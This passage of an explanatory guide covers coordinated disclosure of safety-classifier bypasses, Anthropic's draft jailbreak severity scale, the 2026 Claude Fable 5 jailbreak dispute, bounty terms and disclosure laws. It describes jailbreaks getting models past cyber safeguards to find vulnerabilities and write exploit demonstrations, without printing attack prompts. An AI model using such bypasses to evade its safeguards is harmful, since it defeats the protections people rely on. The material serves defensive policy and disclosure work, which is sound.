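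The non-profit probably doesn't need a private test suite of its own. If it gives the suite to the competing developer that asked for it, the test is no longer secret, and if it grades the competitor itself, it has a stake in the result. The university group could hold the suite, run both classifiers on its own computers and publish both scores, as long as the two developers agree to publication before the test begins.

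## What should happen to the weaknesses a harness finds?

Each run of the non-profit's harness produces a list of bypasses, some of which also work on other organisations' classifiers. Those organisations would want to know about a weakness before scammers do. The standard procedure for this in software security is coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a weakness tells the affected developers privately, gives them time to fix it, and then publishes it.

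### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose the harness finds a way of wording scam messages that gets them past both the non-profit's classifier and a chat company's.

1. The non-profit repeats the attack and records how often it works, on which date and against which version of each classifier.
2. It tries the attack on other classifiers that it has permission to test, to find out who else has the weakness.
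3. It sends each owner a private report, with enough detail to reproduce the attack and a proposed date for publication.
4. The chat company acknowledges the report, reproduces the attack and decides how serious it is.
5. The chat company changes its classifier, and the non-profit runs the attack again, with variations, to check the fix.
6. Both publish on the agreed date, and the chat company credits the non-profit.

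The publication date gives a slow developer a reason to act. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a weakness secret for years by never finishing the repair. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives developers 90 days to release a fix. If they do so in that time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the fix.

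A 90-day wait is a poor fit for many classifiers. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic estimates that it can often fix a vulnerability in 1 to 10 days by adjusting its classifiers, but that an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness may take weeks or months to address. Ninety days would be needlessly long for a quick adjustment and might be too short for a fundamental weakness. The non-profit could ask the chat company which kind of fix is needed before setting the date.

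### What changes when the flaw is in a classifier

When several developers have the same weakness, one of them can expose the others by announcing its own fix early. They need a common publication date, and somebody has to persuade the slowest developer to meet it. Telling more developers also makes a leak more likely, as with a gated archive.

The non-profit can't write privately to most of the forums that downloaded its weights, so it has to announce a new version publicly. Attackers can learn from the announcement that the old version has a weakness, then compare the two versions to find out what changed.

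Fixes are also rarely complete. Say the scam wording worked 80 times out of 100 before the chat company retrained its classifier, and works 4 times out of 100 afterwards. But the classifier now blocks 3 per cent of honest messages, up from 2 per cent, which means 100 more blocked messages a day on a service with 10,000 honest messages a day. The non-profit might disagree if the chat company calls this a fix. To avoid that argument, they can agree in advance on a maximum success rate, measured on variations of the wording that the chat company hasn't trained on, and a maximum rise in false positives.

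A later round of training can undo the repair. If the non-profit retrains its classifier next month to catch a new kind of spam, a few of the 200 old bypasses may start to work again. Ordinary programs have this problem too, but a programmer can usually see which line of code removed the fix, and nobody can read a classifier's weights that way. The non-profit should run every old bypass against each new version before releasing it. The same risk is a reason to keep the exact prompts private after a fix.

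### Four ways to handle a finding

| Policy | Who benefits | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Every owner hears, including those the finder can't identify | Attackers can use the bypass before anyone has a fix |
| Publish everything after a delay | Developers who respond in time | Slow developers and old downloaded copies stay exposed |
| Report privately and never publish | Developers on the finder's list | Other owners never hear, and a developer can ignore the report |
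| Publish the finding without the attack | Customers, who learn which systems failed and how badly | Outsiders can't check the claim, and attackers learn where to look |

Publishing a bypass immediately makes most sense when attackers are already using it, since secrecy then mainly keeps defenders uninformed. It can also be a last resort when a developer refuses to respond. Otherwise, the evidence from software security supports waiting for a fix, as Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute found for exploit code.

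Private reporting suits a bypass that only a few developers can repair, which is the case where Swire's model favours sharing information selectively. But private reporting does not force those developers to act. REPRO offers its attacks to the companies it tested without setting a date for publishing them, and the undisclosed attacks in 0DIN's paid edition have no publication date either.

The last two policies in the table work well together. The non-profit could report the scam wording privately, then publish the names of the affected classifiers, the success rates before and after the fix, and the date of each step. An independent laboratory could hold the exact messages and confirm the figures. This would give a forum owner choosing a classifier nearly all the information that matters, while revealing much less to scammers.

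### Anthropic's scale for grading jailbreaks

A developer that receives dozens of reports has to decide which to fix first, and the finder may disagree with the order. In summer 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a common scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale covers only jailbreaks that unlock help with computer attacks. It has four criteria:

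| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same | The output significantly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | The same technique works on many targets and tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | The technique works on the first or second try |
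| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public, or might as well be |

The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. People can raise that level but never lower it. They might raise it because no quick repair exists, because the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, or because it produced a single very dangerous result, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0, however easy the jailbreak is to use.

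Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find Log4Shell just before then, when no other tool could, would count as serious. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to measure how much a jailbreak adds, but it could hide a weakness that many developers share. If one jailbreak gets the same dangerous help from ten equally capable models, each developer could claim that jailbreaking its own model adds nothing because the other nine give the same help. A fairer comparison would count only what the other models do without a jailbreak.

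The discoverability criterion causes a different problem when a developer is deciding whether to publish a jailbreak. A secret technique scores zero, and publishing it would raise the score to the maximum. A developer could therefore give a secret jailbreak a low grade, publish it because it seems harmless enough, and thereby make it more severe. Anyone who uses the scale to decide on publication should grade each jailbreak twice, once as it stands and once as if the technique were public, and base the decision on the second grade.

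Anthropic hasn't set out what a developer should make public at each severity level, or when someone who reports a medium-level finding can expect a fix. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promises to start deploying preliminary protections against the most severe class of jailbreak, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks, as soon as it has confirmed the severity. It is also creating a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock, and will notify the US government of "significant" jailbreaks.

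The scale would also work badly for the non-profit. A scam message is easy to write without any AI, so a bypass that let every scam through would provide no capability gain and get the lowest grade. Its harm depends on how many people see the messages. A scale for moderation classifiers would need to replace capability gain with something like the number of users exposed and the likely loss to each.

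Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Techzine notes that OpenAI is missing from the list, doubts that Chinese developers would follow an American scheme, and raises the concern that Anthropic is writing rules that would favour itself. The dispute that preceded the draft helps explain this last concern.

### The Fable 5 case

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5. That model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, but Fable 5's classifiers and other safeguards block most of that work. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it.

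Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon called administration officials on the evening of June 11 to share a report on the bypass, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). At least five other companies also contacted officials that night or the next morning. The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, approached the Treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the national cyber director.

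Neither Axios nor Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that Amazon first gave Anthropic a private report and time to respond. If Amazon didn't, it skipped the central step of coordinated disclosure. It may have had a reason, since Nolan also cites an unnamed Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model.

The two sides describe June 12 differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. The fastest repair in Anthropic's 2025 report takes a day, so a 90-minute deadline would have left withdrawal as the only option.

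That evening the government applied export controls that barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The company couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Nolan reports that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

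Users lost access to Fable 5 at about 10 pm on June 12 and got it back on July 1, a little over 18 days later. Techzine rounds this up to three weeks, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds it down to two. On June 26, the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a group of US organisations, more than 100 according to Bove.

### Why people disagreed about its severity

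The administration and Anthropic agreed that the bypass existed. With it, Fable 5 had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The administration treated this as a national security threat. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the vulnerabilities minor and previously known, and said other public models could find them without any bypass.

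Anthropic later tested this claim. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic lists for the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic rates a jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools as CJS-0 on its scale.

These results are strong evidence if they are accurate, because a hacker who could use Kimi K2.7 had little need for the bypass. But Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in the dispute when it ran the tests, and it then drafted a scale that supported its own position. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and agreed that the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders ask. Her opinion is useful outside support, although Anthropic chose to show her the report.

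The government may also have worried that the bypass, though it yielded only routine help in the report's examples, could be a first step towards the abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. Anthropic says that the technique exposed none of those abilities and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. According to Nolan, Semafor reported that officials suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but it was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion in their conversations.

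A neutral assessor could have settled much of this within days by running the report's requests on several other models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, did examine Fable 5's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says the center's researchers found both extraordinarily strong. That is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how serious this particular bypass was.

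Withdrawing the model also hurt defenders. Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter asking the government to reverse the restrictions, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). To fix the bypass, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding, which makes Fable 5 less useful. If the bypass gave attackers nothing new, the fix inconveniences honest programmers for little security benefit.

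### Bounties, silence and legal protection

When Anthropic restored Fable 5, it opened a new channel for security researchers to report possible cyber jailbreaks. The channel runs through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes for many businesses. A programme like this gives researchers an obvious first place to report a weakness, but its terms may also determine whether anyone else learns of it.

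OpenAI's 2025 call for people to attack GPT-5's biology safeguards had strict terms. Participants had to accept a non-disclosure agreement that covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Keeping the prompts secret is easy to defend, because a universal jailbreak for biological weapons could do great harm, but the ban on sharing findings is harder to defend. A participant who found that the safeguards failed in an hour couldn't tell the public, even without explaining how, or warn another developer whose model had the same weakness.

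Better terms would keep the attack secret but limit how long the result stays secret. For instance, a bounty could let the finder report the attack privately to other affected developers immediately, and publish the success rate and the hours the attack took after 60 days. The company could ask for more time if a fix proved difficult, but it would have to give a reason.

Researchers who work outside a bounty have less protection. A company's terms of service may prohibit the requests a test requires, so an honest tester could lose an account or face a lawsuit. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask developers to promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow disclosure rules. They also ask developers to promise not to suspend these researchers' accounts for that work, with independent reviewers helping to decide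 who qualifies. The second promise matters more in daily work, since a ban can end a project long before any legal action.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also proposes a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre that would pass each report to every developer it may affect. The centre would help the non-profit, which doesn't know whom to contact at most companies. It would also hold a very valuable collection of working attacks, so it would need much better security than a small charity can afford. A US executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a related clearinghouse for software, in which federal agencies share information on cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Anthropic has said it will take part.

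### What the law requires developers to publish

California, New York and the European Union have written disclosure rules for the most powerful general AI models. The rules cover a company's safeguards as part of its handling of severe risks. They would not apply to the non-profit because its classifier is far too small.

California's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they apply protections against catastrophic risk, use outsiders to assess whether the protections work, and respond to critical safety incidents. With each new model, they must also publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement.

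Harm counts as "catastrophic" here only if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also come from expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, a model that escapes control, or a cyberattack or certain other crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. A jailbreak that helps a human hacker doesn't obviously fit any of these.

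Developers may redact what they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years.

An amendment brought the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closer to California's law, and the two now have almost the same publication duties and the same grounds for redaction. The RAISE Act requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

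The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) is voluntary, though signing it is one way for a company to show it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security covers models that pose systemic risk, meaning risk on a very large scale. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports if and as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. The model report summaries include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment results and the protections in place.

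| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Law from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Published about safeguards | How large developers apply protections and assess them | The same, in detail | High-level description, where necessary |
| Published about testing | Summary of catastrophic risk assessments, results and outsiders' involvement | The same | High-level results, where necessary |
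| What developers may remove | Trade secrets and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | The same | Details that would undermine protections, and sensitive commercial information |
| Duty to explain removals | Yes, as far as the reasons for secrecy allow | The same | None in the publication measure |

These publication duties don't cover a classifier's weights, harness code, test prompts or individual bypasses. Both American laws also require private reports of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. But an incident normally has to involve actual harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. On the public facts, the Fable 5 bypass involved neither. Reports of qualifying incidents are exempt from public records requests, and the public gets only anonymised totals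 once a year.

The EU code goes further in protecting outside testers. Signatories agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators they have given access to, as long as the evaluators meet certain conditions, including following the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing a finding would materially increase the risk. The code doesn't apply this standard to bounties, but a bounty that permanently bars participants from publishing their results would be hard to reconcile with it.

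The American redaction rule would be useful well beyond the companies it covers. The non-profit could follow it voluntarily by keeping the unredacted versions of its reports and stating in each published one that it removed, say, 14 working messages because two other classifiers were still vulnerable to them. Readers would know that something was missing and why, but they would have to trust the explanation, because the redaction clauses in both laws require developers to keep the unredacted versions but give no one a right to inspect them.
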